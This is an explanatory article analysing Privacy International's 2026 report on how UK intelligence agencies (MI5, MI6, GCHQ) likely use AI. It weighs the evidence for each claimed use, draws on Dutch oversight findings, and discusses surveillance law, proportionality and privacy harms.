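# Privacy International's 2026 report on the use and regulation of AI in UK intelligence agencies

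## The report, its authors and the argument it makes

*Artificial Intelligence Agencies: The Use and Regulation of AI in UK Intelligence Agencies* is a report by the London campaign group Privacy International on how Britain's three intelligence agencies, MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, use artificial intelligence, and how UK law controls that use. Privacy International published it on 3 November 2026 with a long essay, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, and a short article, *What are the dangers of Intelligence Agencies using AI tools for surveillance?*. The work took about a year. The account of the argument here is based on Privacy International's published summaries.

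The report has three key findings. The first is that the agencies are likely using AI for tasks such as summarising and translating material, picking out key information from large amounts of data, analysing sentiment (the attitude or emotion in a piece of text) and profiling people. The second is that the agencies can escape a number of safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law. The third is that there are serious gaps in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which was amended in 2024 and governs interception, hacking, communications data and the bulk data that the agencies hold.

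In the essay, Privacy International adds that AI can likely map relationships, track and predict people's movements and identify intelligence targets, and that nearly all of this happens in secret. It suggests that the new tools may change surveillance as much as the public's move onto the unencrypted internet did in the 1990s, when anyone tapping the cables could read much of people's private communication. The report ends by recommending stronger safeguards and some outright prohibitions, above all on automated decisions that significantly affect a person and are made without meaningful human involvement.

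### Privacy International

Privacy International was founded in 1990 and is a registered UK charity. On its *About Us* page, it describes itself as the first organisation to campaign internationally on privacy. It investigates government surveillance and the companies that supply it, brings court cases, lobbies for stronger privacy laws and publishes research. Several human rights lawyers sit on its board of trustees, among them Martin Scheinin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counterterrorism.

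Privacy International had a firm view of government AI before it began this project. In August 2025 it told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that in more than thirty years it had never seen the UK deploy a technology with such abandon, and that ministers had spent nearly a decade missing chances to give AI tools a proper legal basis (Privacy International, 2025). The same submission grants that AI may bring considerable gains to society. The group says it started asking about the intelligence agencies some months later. It is sensible to read the report as advocacy, though that does not make its findings wrong.

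The report is also advocacy by people who know the subject well, largely because they have spent years suing the agencies over it. One of those cases brought out confidential files on the agencies' collections of personal data. Privacy International's legal officer, Millie Graham Wood, said that such data could include medical records, financial data and the petitions a person had signed, and that the agencies themselves admitted most of it concerned people under no suspicion (The Intercept, 2016). In May 2021, after Privacy International and other organisations and activists had fought the case for eight years, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled that UK law on the mass interception of internet traffic had breached the rights to privacy and free expression. The ruling concerned the law that the Investigatory Powers Act replaced, and it did not forbid mass interception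 as such.

In a 2023 case brought by Privacy International and Liberty, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the agencies, found that MI5 had unlawfully retained intercepted data between late 2014 and April 2019, and that the Home Office had kept approving the warrants without making adequate enquiries. Reuters reported in *Britain unlawfully issued surveillance warrants for nearly five years* (2023) that the tribunal refused to quash any warrants or order MI5 to delete data because it said this would damage national security. The tribunal also dismissed the claimants' wider challenge to the effectiveness of the safeguards in the Act and its predecessor. Since that challenge failed, an argument in 2026 that the same Act has serious gaps needs to show what has changed, whether through AI or the 2024 amendments.

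### The three agencies

MI5, formally the Security Service, deals with threats to national security inside the UK. It says these range from terrorism to attempts by other states to harm people in the country. It says it investigates by obtaining, analysing and assessing intelligence, then works with partners to disrupt the threat.

MI6, formally the Secret Intelligence Service, collects intelligence on the actions and intentions of people abroad. It contributes its traditional skill, recruiting and running agents, to the National Cyber Force, a joint unit of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Its chief, Blaise Metreweli, called the agency an early adopter of AI in a speech, CBS News reported on 5 December 2026 in *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*.

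The Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ) handles signals intelligence and cyber security. The *Intelligence Services Act 1994* allows it to monitor, make use of or interfere with electromagnetic, acoustic and other emissions and the equipment that produces them, and to obtain information from encrypted material. In practice, this covers phone calls, internet traffic, radio signals and the devices that send and receive them. The Act also gives GCHQ the job of advising others.

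The three agencies share one budget, the Single Intelligence Account. According to the *Security and Intelligence Agencies Financial Statement 2024-25* (2025), the Prime Minister has overall responsibility for intelligence and security, and each agency head reports every year to the Prime Minister and the relevant Secretary of State.

All three agencies are hard to study from outside. Nobody can use the Freedom of Information Act to get documents from them. They also have a policy of neither confirming nor denying claims about their operations. MI5 defends this policy by arguing that if it denied one claim, people would take its silence about the next as an admission. A researcher who asks whether MI5 runs a particular AI tool on a particular database will therefore get no answer.

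### Warrants, the double lock and bulk powers

A warrant is a written authorisation for something that would otherwise be unlawful, such as reading a person's messages or breaking into their phone. Under the Investigatory Powers Act, an agency applies for a warrant to a Secretary of State, a senior minister. The minister must conclude that the intrusion is necessary for a purpose the Act recognises, such as national security, and proportionate, meaning no greater than that purpose justifies. Except in urgent cases, a Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, must then review and approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect. These two approvals are known as the double lock. The Act requires the commissioner to apply the principles that courts use in judicial review, which broadly means checking whether the minister's conclusion was lawful and reasonable,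 with particular care where privacy is at stake, rather than making the decision afresh.

The Commissioners belong to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office, or IPCO, which also inspects the agencies and reports on how they use their powers.

The powers are either targeted or bulk. A targeted power starts from a particular person, group, place or operation. For example, if MI5 suspects someone of planning an attack, it might get a warrant to intercept that person's calls. With a bulk power, the agency first obtains a large body of data, most of it about people of no interest, and analysts then search it for the few who are of interest. The Act provides four bulk powers: bulk interception, bulk acquisition of communications data (the who, when and where of a message, but not its content), bulk hacking, and the retention and examination of bulk personal datasets. A bulk personal dataset,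 such as an electoral register, contains personal data about many people, most of them of no intelligence interest, and is held for analysis.

Police forces and other public bodies can use several of the targeted powers, but only the intelligence agencies have the bulk ones. The Security Minister, Dan Jarvis, said in a speech on 10 November 2026 (*Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*) that public authorities had made more than 350,000 authorised requests for targeted communications data in 2025, over 100,000 of them for drugs offences. This figure gives at least a rough sense of scale, because each request concerns a particular inquiry. A single bulk warrant can cover data about millions of people, so counting bulk warrants would not show the scale of their use.

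The line between the two forms is not always clear. According to Privacy International, the government argued in a case about computer hacking that one warrant could in principle lawfully cover every mobile phone in a UK city. The High Court ruled in January 2021 that the agencies could not rely on general warrants of that kind for certain forms of hacking or for wide-ranging interference with property.

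Spyscape's *Spy AI* explains that the 2016 Act required the full double lock for bulk personal datasets, meaning that a Secretary of State had to authorise the warrant and a Judicial Commissioner had to approve it. The 2024 amendment created lighter rules for datasets in which people have low or no reasonable expectation of privacy. Privacy International had objected to this new category before its report on AI, in *PI response to Home Office consultation on codes of practice*, which made 23 recommendations for reform.

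### How a model is trained and then used

An AI model of the kind at issue is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. The parameters start out more or less random, and so do the outputs. To train the model, a developer feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After millions or billions of repetitions, the model gives useful outputs for inputs it was not trained on. Depending on the data and the goal, it might translate Arabic, match faces or flag an unusual pattern of bank transfers.

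The developer then normally fixes the parameters, and people start using the model by supplying new inputs, from which the computer calculates outputs. The model can now run without its training data, so the developer could delete that data without affecting how the model works. But models sometimes reproduce passages, names or personal details from their training data, so deleting the original file does not always remove everything that was in it.

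Suppose an agency holds ten million travel records. It could buy a finished model and run it over the records to list travellers with unusual itineraries. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so if the agency later deletes the records, nothing remains of them except what analysts copied into reports. Alternatively, the agency could train its own model on the records. If it then deletes them, it still has the model, which retains patterns from the journeys and perhaps some of the journeys themselves. Rules about holding and examining a dataset fit the first case fairly well, but it is far less clear whether they cover the model in the second.

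In the short article, Privacy International does not distinguish between these cases. It writes that the ability of AI systems to "learn" and retain vast amounts of information is one reason existing regulation is insufficient. This is a fair description of training but a misleading one of ordinary use, because a model with fixed parameters keeps nothing from a document that an analyst puts through it unless someone stores the document and trains on it afterwards. Training on bulk data is a real possibility, though. In 2023, Verdict's trade-press article *UK intelligence agencies pressuring UK government towards relaxing AI regulations* had already linked the proposal for lighter rules on bulk personal datasets to their use in training AI.

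### The argument in five steps

Privacy International does not set out its case as a numbered argument, but the summaries support this reconstruction:

1. The agencies are likely using AI to analyse large amounts of personal data.
2. Such analysis harms privacy and other rights in ways that older methods did not.
3. General laws on data protection, human rights and equality contain exemptions that free the agencies from many of their safeguards.
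4. The Investigatory Powers Act, which Parliament wrote for exactly these powers, leaves serious gaps when the agencies use AI.
5. Therefore the UK should strengthen the safeguards and ban some uses altogether.

The argument does not depend equally on all its premises. Premise 1 makes the matter urgent, but the legal claims could hold without it, because any gap in the Act's coverage of models trained on bulk data would exist whether or not GCHQ has built one yet. For Premise 2, Privacy International has to show that AI makes a difference in kind or at least in scale. It gives three reasons: AI gives the agencies an incentive to collect more data, makes mistakes where mistakes have serious consequences, and lets the agencies analyse far more data than people could. The group compares the result to a change from spearfishing to trawling, in which data once used to investigate known threats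 is now used to predict them. A reader who thinks bulk powers already amounted to trawling in 2016, and that the Act's safeguards answered the concern then, will want to know what is new.

Premise 3 proves little by itself. A government can reply that the agencies have exemptions from general law because a special, stricter law applies to them, which is roughly how ministers describe the Investigatory Powers Act. A week after the report came out, Jarvis told IPCO's conference that the idea behind the Act had stood the test of time and that the Commissioner was no rubber stamp. He also recalled that the Labour opposition of 2016 had denied that the bill was a plan for mass surveillance. The exemptions are tolerable if this picture of the Act is right, but not if the Act fails to make up for them, as premise 4 claims, so most of the dispute is about premise 4.

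The two parts of the conclusion also need different support. Gaps in a statute are a reason to close them, but a ban requires the further claim that no safeguard would make the use acceptable. A reader could accept all four premises and still reject that claim.

Privacy International says that it relied on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries' practice and from what AI tools can do, and it words its claims cautiously. The short article uses "likely" five times in statements about the agencies and their tools, and says that the agencies "appear to be" using AI in several ways. It uses "know" for only one claim about current practice, that the agencies use AI to analyse huge amounts of data, and cites the heads of GCHQ and MI6 in support. It says only that it is "likely" that the data is personal, that private companies supply some of the software and that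 the tools identify targets. The article cites no comparable statement from MI5, the agency whose work most concerns people in the UK.

The claims about law are much less cautious. The article calls existing regulation "simply insufficient" and the legal framework far from adequate. The essay states without qualification that the UK agencies use AI with few guardrails or consequences, and uses "we suspect" only for other countries' agencies. The difference in tone is defensible because the statutes are public and the operations are not, so outsiders can check the legal premises most thoroughly.

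## What is known about the agencies' use of AI

Outsiders have little direct evidence of how MI5, MI6 and GCHQ use AI, in large part because of freedom of information law. The Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone request information from public bodies, does not cover the three agencies. Researchers can ask departments such as the Home Office or the Cabinet Office instead, but section 23 of the Act lets those departments withhold information that came from the agencies or relates to them, without weighing the public interest.

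Campaigners can find out somewhat more about ordinary government departments. According to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, described Home Office tools that summarise asylum interviews, check the contents of new arrivals' phones and help to prioritise immigration cases. The group complained that officials had cited national security when they refused requests for information or blacked out parts of documents. The Home Office replied publicly that trained specialists make the asylum decisions and that it plans to publish updated results on the tools. The intelligence agencies' policy of neither confirming nor denying rules out such a reply.

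Privacy International worked from public statements, policy documents, procurement requests and leaks, and filled the gaps with others' findings on British police forces and foreign intelligence services. Litigation can reveal more, as it did with the bulk data files that The Intercept described in 2016, but such cases take years, and those files predate the current generation of AI.

Public statements are also a skewed sample of the agencies' uses of AI. Agency heads who talk about AI are often trying to recruit staff, attract technology companies or show ministers that the agency is keeping up. Translation suits such speeches better than profiling does, so the uses the agencies have mentioned are probably among the least controversial. Agency heads could also exaggerate the importance of small trials for the same reasons.

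### What the agencies have said

In 2020 GCHQ commissioned a study of AI in national security from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London. For the study, Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva consulted people from the national security community, law enforcement, private companies, universities and civil society. They saw three main opportunities for AI in intelligence analysis, cyber security and the automation of administrative work, according to ITPro's *UK spies need AI to counter cyber threats, says GCHQ report*.

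The RUSI researchers were much less hopeful about prediction. City AM's *British spies urged to use artificial intelligence to fight security threats* reported that they thought AI was unlikely to foresee threats from would-be terrorists or criminals and could not replace human judgement. AI has improved enormously since 2020, but part of the difficulty remains because terrorist attacks are rare, so developers have few past cases for training a system to predict who will commit one.

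The study was advice about what the agencies could do, so it is weak evidence of what they did next. GCHQ was more specific in a 2021 paper on the ethics of AI. It proposed using AI to find child abuse images and messages from sexual predators. It also wanted to analyse financial transactions for signs of drug smuggling and human trafficking, and to map the connections between the people behind them. Privacy International describes mapping relationships as a likely use of AI, and GCHQ had set it out as a plan more than five years earlier.

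Lord Anderson, a senior barrister and member of the House of Lords, reviewed the Investigatory Powers Act for the government in 2023. His review reported that the agencies wanted some bulk personal datasets for training machine-learning models and found the existing rules burdensome. He recommended lighter rules for less sensitive datasets. The review is stronger evidence of the agencies' intentions than of their practice, but they would hardly have complained about the burden unless they were already doing such work or expected to start soon.

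The most informative statement about MI6's use of AI is a 2024 Financial Times article by its then chief, Richard Moore, and the then director of the CIA, William Burns. In the passage that Privacy International quotes, they said that their agencies were using AI for intelligence work, including summarising material, coming up with ideas and helping to identify key information in a "sea of data".

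Moore and Burns also wrote that they were training AI to "red team" their own operations, which means acting as an adversary trying to discover them. This is an explicit public statement that the two services train models as well as use them, but it concerns data about the services' own activities. It does not establish that either has trained a model on bulk data about the public.

The word "we" is somewhat ambiguous because the two men wrote for both services at once. A reader cannot tell whether MI6 and the CIA each do everything on the list, or how far MI6 depends on American tools. The natural reading is that both do all of it to some extent.

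In GCHQ's first annual lecture, at Bletchley Park in May 2026, its director, Anne Keast-Butler, said that the agency was embedding frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models, deeper into its operations. The purposes she gave were enhancing algorithms, translating foreign languages and finding "needles in haystacks" faster than before. She also said that GCHQ exploits ever more data and has new partnerships with frontier AI labs, which she did not name. ThePrint's *Russia scaling up 'hybrid activity' against Europe, from seabed to cyberspace* (2026) carries the full text of the lecture.

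Much of the lecture concerned defence. GCHQ had drawn up a blueprint for a national cyber defence system built on agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one. Keast-Butler's remark about haystacks could therefore refer to searching network traffic for malicious software or for a person, but she did not say which. She did not mention profiling, sentiment analysis or tracking people's movements. She said that everything GCHQ does is legal, responsible and proportionate.

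Neither she nor the two chiefs said outright that the data was personal. But GCHQ's job is signals intelligence, and people wrote or spoke nearly every message it might want to translate. An intercepted email normally reveals its sender, its recipient and something about them both. If GCHQ uses AI to translate even part of what it intercepts, it is using AI on personal data. Some of the material may be technical documents or foreign newspapers, but it would be very strange if all of it were. Privacy International calls the use of AI on personal data "likely", which is too cautious, at least for GCHQ. It remains uncertain how many people the data covers and what else the models do with it.

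MI6 discussed AI again in December 2026, a month after Privacy International's report, when its chief, Blaise Metreweli, spoke at the Doha Forum. CBS News described the agency as an "early adopter" of AI, but that phrase is the reporters' paraphrase of the speech, and the article quotes no example of what MI6 had adopted. The Associated Press story in Broadband Breakfast's *British Spy Chief Warns of AI's 'Catastrophic Risks' and Cyber Disruption Ahead* (2026) has almost the same wording, so it is not separate confirmation. Most of the reported speech was about other people's misuse of AI, but Metreweli did say that MI6 was "with the labs", which suggests some contact with the companies that build the models.

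MI5 has disclosed the least about its use of AI. Its director general, Ken McCallum, spoke at length about AI in October 2026 and announced a new centre for assessing AI threats, which will draw on bodies such as the AI Security Institute and the National Crime Agency. According to elbalad.news' *جهاز الأمن الداخلي البريطاني*, an Arabic account of the speech, McCallum said he had to make the service evolve faster than people usually like. But the centre will assess what terrorists, hostile states and the technology itself might do, so its creation is not evidence that MI5 uses AI on its own data.

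### Money and contracts

Privacy International also reports that in July 2025 the government gave the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, which invests public money in technology start-ups, a further £330 million over four years for "dual-use" technologies, which have both civilian and security applications. Privacy International writes that these "may include AI". It is right to be cautious, because the fund invests in products it hopes will be useful to national security, and an investment does not show that MI5, MI6 or GCHQ uses the product.

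The other main piece of evidence is a 2021 contract, reported by the Financial Times, under which the government hired Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to host data for the intelligence agencies. Running AI over a large body of data takes a lot of storage and processing power, and cloud providers rent out both. In 2024, Moore and Burns wrote that cloud technology let their data scientists make the most of the data they held. Without that remark, the contract would be weak evidence of AI use, since an organisation with a lot of files might move them to the cloud for other reasons.

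Some of the spending in the essay has even less to do with the agencies. Privacy International notes that Stargate UK, a 2025 deal with OpenAI to strengthen Britain's computing capacity, is not an intelligence project. The essay also mentions American spending on chips and data centres, which gives some indication of where the field is heading but is not evidence of what British agencies have bought.

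Spending is good evidence of the agencies' computing capacity but doesn't show how they use it, because the same servers can translate a phone call, store payroll records or rank suspects. It gives some support to Privacy International's claim that the agencies are likely working with private companies on AI, but the agencies' own statements are better evidence. Moore and Burns wrote that they could not do the work alone and relied on a network of partnerships with the private sector, and Keast-Butler has since confirmed GCHQ's links with AI labs.

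### What the Dutch watchdog found

The Netherlands is a useful comparison because an official body with access to its intelligence services has published findings about their data and AI. That body, a review committee called the CTIVD, checks whether the general service (AIVD) and the military service (MIVD) act lawfully. It issued two relevant reports in 2026.

CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) covers bulk datasets, which Dutch rules define much as British law defines bulk personal datasets. Some run to millions of lines. The committee found that the services use them on a large scale and in more and more departments. In the simplest case, an officer looks up a telephone number to see whose it is. The services can also analyse more complex data, such as airline passenger records, to find previously unknown threats. The AIVD once used location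 data from a bulk dataset to identify Dutch people who had joined Islamic State.

The services must normally judge how far each dataset intrudes on privacy and restrict access accordingly. They must also remove data they don't need. If they obtained the data by hacking or another special power, they must destroy it after eighteen months unless a minister grants an extension. But the CTIVD found that some departments had exempted datasets from these rules, reasoning that the datasets only supported the services' work and did not feed directly into intelligence. The committee's examples of support work include improving models or applications. It concluded that the exemption had no legal basis and was unlawful, though it accepted that limiting access to a few staff had given people reasonable protection in practice.

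The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom went further, saying that the services appeared to be training their own AI on citizens' data and even buying data that came from leaks, as Security.NL's *Bits of Freedom* reported. This could well be true, since training is an obvious way to improve a model. But the CTIVD's phrase also covers testing a model or improving ordinary software, and the committee did not say it had found an AI model trained on a particular bulk dataset.

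The responsible ministers, Heerma and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius (2026), played the matter down in their reply to parliament, *Aanbieding beleidsreactie CTIVD rapport nr. 84 over verwerking van bulkdatasets*. They said the support datasets held mainly technical data and very little personal data, and that their uses included testing and technical or cryptographic research. But they accepted that the policy lacked a legal basis, and promised to address this when the government revises the intelligence law.

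The Dutch ministers were more forthcoming about the purpose of bulk data in general. They said that the services use it to identify targets and map networks, and that seeing wider patterns helps them to predict new threats in time. Privacy International describes similar uses in the UK. The ministers were talking about recognising networks and patterns, such as unusual movements of foreign ships in the North Sea. This is a different kind of prediction from forecasting what one individual will do, which the RUSI researchers doubted a machine could do.

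However, when the CTIVD closely examined a selection of datasets, it found that officers were running targeted searches for particular details rather than combing through everything. It also found no sign of improper algorithms. The worst failings were that staff had access to restricted data without authorisation, and that it was often impossible to tell from the logs whether a search had been permissible.

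In September, the committee found that both services were increasingly using AI and automated data analysis to structure, filter and analyse what they collect, as summarised in CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026). Rules and safeguards had fallen behind, and neither service had a central overview of its systems. The Hague Insider's *Dutch watchdog warns intelligence services...* (2026) mentions summarising texts and mapping networks as uses. Nieuws.nl's *CTIVD* reports that the services mostly build their own applications, or buy a system and largely configure it themselves, and that not every employee knows which systems contain AI.

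That last detail is a reason to be wary of firm claims about the UK, in either direction. If officers inside a service can be unsure where it uses AI, a campaign group outside will certainly miss some uses, and a minister who gives a reassuring answer may not know about all of them either. The Dutch reports also suggest that agencies can disclose some information about their use of AI while keeping other details secret. In New Zealand, which belongs to the same intelligence alliance as the UK, the inspector-general also reviewed how the country's two intelligence agencies use or plan to use AI, and released a public summary, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence* (Horsley, 2026).

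### From police and foreign practice to the UK agencies

The table groups the uses of AI that Privacy International attributes to the agencies by the best evidence for each. "Stated" means an agency, its head or an official reviewer has said so. "Inferred" means the claim is based on spending or contracts. "Extrapolated" means it is based on what police forces or other countries do, or on what the technology can do.

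| Claimed use | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Stated | Heads of MI6 and the CIA, 2024 |
| Translating | Stated | Director of GCHQ, 2026 |
| Finding key information | Stated | Heads of MI6 and the CIA, 2024; director of GCHQ, 2026 |
| Working with private AI companies | Stated in general terms; details inferred | GCHQ's partnerships with AI labs; Amazon contract; investment fund |
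| Mapping relationships | Stated as a plan | GCHQ's 2021 paper; current Dutch practice |
| Identifying targets | Extrapolated | Dutch ministers on bulk data; GCHQ's 2021 plan to find predators' messages comes close |
| Tracking movement | Extrapolated | Dutch use of location data; British police |
| Predicting movement | Extrapolated | Capability of the tools; Dutch analysis of shipping is a distant parallel |
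| Sentiment analysis | Extrapolated | Capability of the tools; US monitoring of social media |

Privacy International openly extrapolates from the police to the agencies, which it says "might be doing something similar" on a larger scale. It cites British police forces' work with the American data company Palantir on a real-time surveillance network. The possibility is worth taking seriously because the agencies can buy the same products and have more use for them. Only the agencies hold the bulk powers, and bulk collection produces more data than people can read. Much of the work is also similar, since a detective and an MI5 officer both want to know whom a suspect has been talking to.

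The inference is strongest where the extra use is a small technical step from one that an agency has admitted. Sentiment analysis is the clearest example. An analyst who can use a language model to summarise a thousand messages need only change the instruction to find which of them are angry or sympathetic to a banned group. No UK agency has said that it does this, but it would take a deliberate rule to stop staff from doing it, so the low grade in the table probably understates how likely it is.

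To predict where somebody will go next, an agency would need a steady supply of location data about that person, a system designed for the purpose, and results it considered reliable enough to act on. A general-purpose language model provides none of these. The agencies have the powers to obtain such data in some circumstances, and other software can look for patterns in it, but nothing GCHQ or MI6 has said about translation or summaries makes such prediction much more probable.

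In one of the American cases that Privacy International cites, officials reportedly used AI to review foreign students' social media accounts as part of a programme to revoke visas. The case shows that a government can run such a programme, but it is weak evidence of how MI5, MI6 and GCHQ use AI, because it concerns immigration enforcement and those agencies do not issue or cancel visas. The closer British comparison would be the Home Office, which already uses AI on immigration cases.

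The Dutch services are a much better comparison, since they do the same kind of work with the same kind of data, but parts of their experience may not apply to the UK. They broke Dutch rules by treating some datasets as mere support material, which is not evidence that British agencies have broken British rules. UK law also makes it harder to hold a bulk personal dataset, because the full regime requires double-lock approval. The Dutch services can buy a dataset or accept one from an informant under their general powers, without that kind of approval.

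Secrecy can slow adoption too. A police force can send many of its records to a supplier's ordinary cloud service, but an intelligence agency cannot put the name of an agent into a commercial chatbot. It has to run the model on secure systems and vet the people who maintain it. This may be why the Dutch services build and configure so much themselves. These requirements are a reason to expect delays and different products, although the British agencies have had secure cloud hosting under contract since 2021 and are probably past the worst delays.

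MI5 has said almost nothing about its own use of AI, so claims about it rely on extrapolation more than claims about the other agencies do. But AI may affect MI5's work even if it runs few models itself. In the lecture that ThePrint published, Keast-Butler said that GCHQ acts "seamlessly" with MI5 and MI6 so that intelligence leads to action. If GCHQ's software picks a name out of a large body of intercepted data and passes it on, MI5 may open an investigation because of an AI system it does not own.

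## How AI analysis could harm privacy and other rights

Privacy International's second premise is that AI analysis harms people's rights in ways that older methods did not. It fears that agencies with AI will collect more data and combine datasets to learn things no single dataset contains, and that errors and bias will lead them to the wrong people. Each claim needs its own evidence, because an agency could cause one of these harms without the others. For example, GCHQ could use a very accurate model to work out things about people that it has no legitimate reason to know.

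### Intrusion and proportionality

Intrusion means interference with a person's private life. In UK law, the main protection against it is Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers private and family life, home and correspondence. A state may still interfere for reasons such as national security, but only if the law allows it and the interference is necessary and proportionate.

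British courts test proportionality with four questions, which the Supreme Court set out in a 2013 case about Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank. Courts ask whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure helps to achieve that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would do, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance between the individual and the community. AI mostly affects the answers to the last two questions.

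In *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI*, Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) tried to adapt this test so that officers could apply it to automated analysis. They wrote for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and drew on interviews and focus groups with 14 people, mostly from government and law enforcement. Calder also chaired the panel that advises IPCO on technology, so the paper reflects the view of people fairly close to the agencies.

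Their framework is a list of questions under six headings: datasets, results, human inspection, the design of the tool, data management, and time and resources. An officer might have to say whether a tool automates an existing process or adds a new capability, or whether its results could lead to further collection. The framework produces no score. The researchers considered measuring intrusion numerically, but several interviewees, especially lawyers, thought numbers would give false confidence or miss the context.

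They also distinguish targeted intrusion, which affects people of intelligence interest, from collateral intrusion, which affects everyone else. If MI5 intercepts a suspect's calls, it will also hear the suspect's mother, and the intrusion on her is collateral. Nearly all the intrusion from a bulk personal dataset is collateral.

### The incentive to collect more

Bellaby (2024), in *The ethical problems of ‘intelligence–AI’*, describes how intelligence agencies gather more information than they can review. AI can clear this bottleneck, making each additional dataset more useful. Developers also need data to train models, which gives agencies a reason to keep records irrelevant to any current investigation.

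The best British evidence for this incentive is Lord Anderson's 2023 finding that the agencies wanted some bulk personal datasets for training. Janjeva and colleagues describe another way collection could grow, in which an agency analyses the data it has to identify further sources, collects from those, and repeats the process. One of their interviewees, a lawyer outside government, asked whether AI would lead to more authorised collection, and whether that would matter in its own right.

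AI could also reduce the amount of data agencies collect. An agency might use a model to discard images of irrelevant people before storing them, or to select a small amount of useful data instead of copying everything. The CETaS researchers take this possibility seriously, and they recommend that agencies which justify intrusion now by promising less later should measure whether it falls. This is sensible, because agencies may be reluctant to discard data they might want later.

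Privacy International supports its claim mainly with American examples, in which the Trump administration collected and analysed more data for border and immigration policing. The government expanded its data collection and its use of AI at the same time, but the examples don't show that one caused the other. Bellaby's bottleneck is slight evidence against the claim, because agencies were already collecting more data than they could read before they had AI to analyse it. A direct test would need figures for how much data the British agencies held before and after they adopted AI, which they don't publish.

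### What combined datasets reveal

Privacy International compares combined data to a puzzle, in which an innocuous piece of information helps to complete a picture of somebody's life. Suppose a woman's phone location records show that she was at a large hospital every third Tuesday. Her bank records show a taxi home on each of those days and, a month later, a payment to a wig shop. No single record shows that she has cancer, but anybody who saw them together would suspect it.

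Bellaby argues that this kind of cross-referencing is a separate violation of privacy, greater than the sum of the intrusions from each dataset. He cites research that used postcode, date of birth and gender to re-identify people in anonymous data with 87% accuracy. That figure comes from the United States, where a ZIP code can cover thousands of people. A full British postcode covers about fifteen addresses on average, so the same three facts would single out almost anyone in the UK. In another of his examples, Netflix released viewing records without names, and researchers identified some of the viewers by comparing the records with public film reviews.

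Neither case needed modern AI, because matching tables is an old technique and an analyst can do much of it with two spreadsheets. AI can also match material that doesn't come in tables, such as photographs, recorded speech and long conversations in several languages, and can do so for everyone in a dataset rather than for one person the analyst has chosen. It can also infer things that no dataset states, and Bellaby mentions sexual orientation, religion and political views as examples. These inferences can expose something private if they are right or create a false record on an intimate subject if they are wrong, and the person is unlikely to find out either way.

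Much of this data is already public, but Bellaby argues that people who post something online have not given up their privacy in it. He compares a public social media page to a walled garden, visible to one's peers rather than to the world at large, and argues that agencies would need informed consent before collecting posts in bulk. Posting does not imply that consent, just as lending a friend a car does not imply agreement to its use in a bank robbery, even if the lender never asked what the friend had planned.

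Consent is too strict a test for intelligence work, though. No agency can ask a suspect for permission, and Article 8 lets the state interfere with privacy without it. A weaker version of Bellaby's point still holds. A person who publishes a holiday photograph has agreed to let strangers see it, but not to let the state match the face in it with a protest or a medical appointment. This matters for the lighter rules on datasets with low or no reasonable expectation of privacy, because a dataset could meet that description by itself but become revealing once an agency combines it with others.

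In its submission to Parliament's human rights committee, Privacy International (2025) argued that AI threatens people's anonymity in physical spaces as well as online, with consequences for free expression and peaceful assembly. A police officer watching a march will recognise a few faces at most. Facial recognition can identify many more of the marchers, and people who expect this may stay at home.

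### Whether a machine can intrude

In December 2005 President George W. Bush admitted that he had authorised the National Security Agency, the American counterpart of GCHQ, to monitor some communications without warrants. Some prominent lawyers saw little harm in computers screening communications. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) quotes the judge Richard Posner, who wrote that machine processing of data "cannot, as such, invade privacy", and Charles Fried, who asked whether impersonal, computerised screening truly violated anyone's privacy. The paper treats this argument as increasingly popular, and asks whether people would have reason to worry even if the agencies' intentions were entirely benevolent.

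Posner's view has some merit. A computer that sorts a million emails doesn't gossip about them or think less of the people who wrote them. If an analyst sees only the hundred it selects, the other senders avoid one of the main things people dislike about surveillance, a stranger reading their emails. A government lawyer whom Janjeva and colleagues interviewed took the milder position that selection by machine does invade privacy, but less seriously while no human is aware of the material.

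European human rights law treats automated analysis of personal data as an interference with privacy, even if no person sees the results. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that storing information about someone's private life is itself an interference, whether or not anybody uses it later. In its 2021 ruling on mass interception, the Grand Chamber said the interference grows from the first collection, through automated searching, to an analyst's examination of the results. On this view, a machine's analysis usually intrudes less than a person's.

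In the leading British case on the question, Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition cameras, which scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. In 2020 the Court of Appeal accepted that scanning Bridges had affected his rights, but called the impact negligible. He argued that the court should also consider the impact on everyone else the cameras had scanned. The judges replied that an impact of very little weight does not become weightier because others experience it too, and that the balance was not a matter of "simple multiplication". Bridges won his appeal on other grounds, including that the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where.

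The ruling is an imperfect guide to intelligence work. The police system deleted unmatched faces almost immediately, whereas an agency can hold a dataset for months or years and return to it with new questions. Parliament also treated the number of people affected as important when it gave bulk personal datasets their own regime, because they contain so many people of no interest to the agencies. For some harms, it is right to multiply the risk to each person by the number of people affected. If each scan carries a small risk of a serious mistake, the number of people who suffer one rises in proportion to the number scanned.

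People who argue about whether machine analysis is more or less intrusive than human analysis often have different amounts of human analysis in mind. Imagine that GCHQ lawfully holds a million messages. If the alternative to AI is analysts reading all of them, AI is less intrusive because people would read far fewer messages. But GCHQ probably never had enough analysts for that. If they would have read only two thousand, AI interprets 998,000 messages that nobody would otherwise have examined. Most of the senders lose some privacy, even if the few whose messages an analyst would have opened by mistake gain some.

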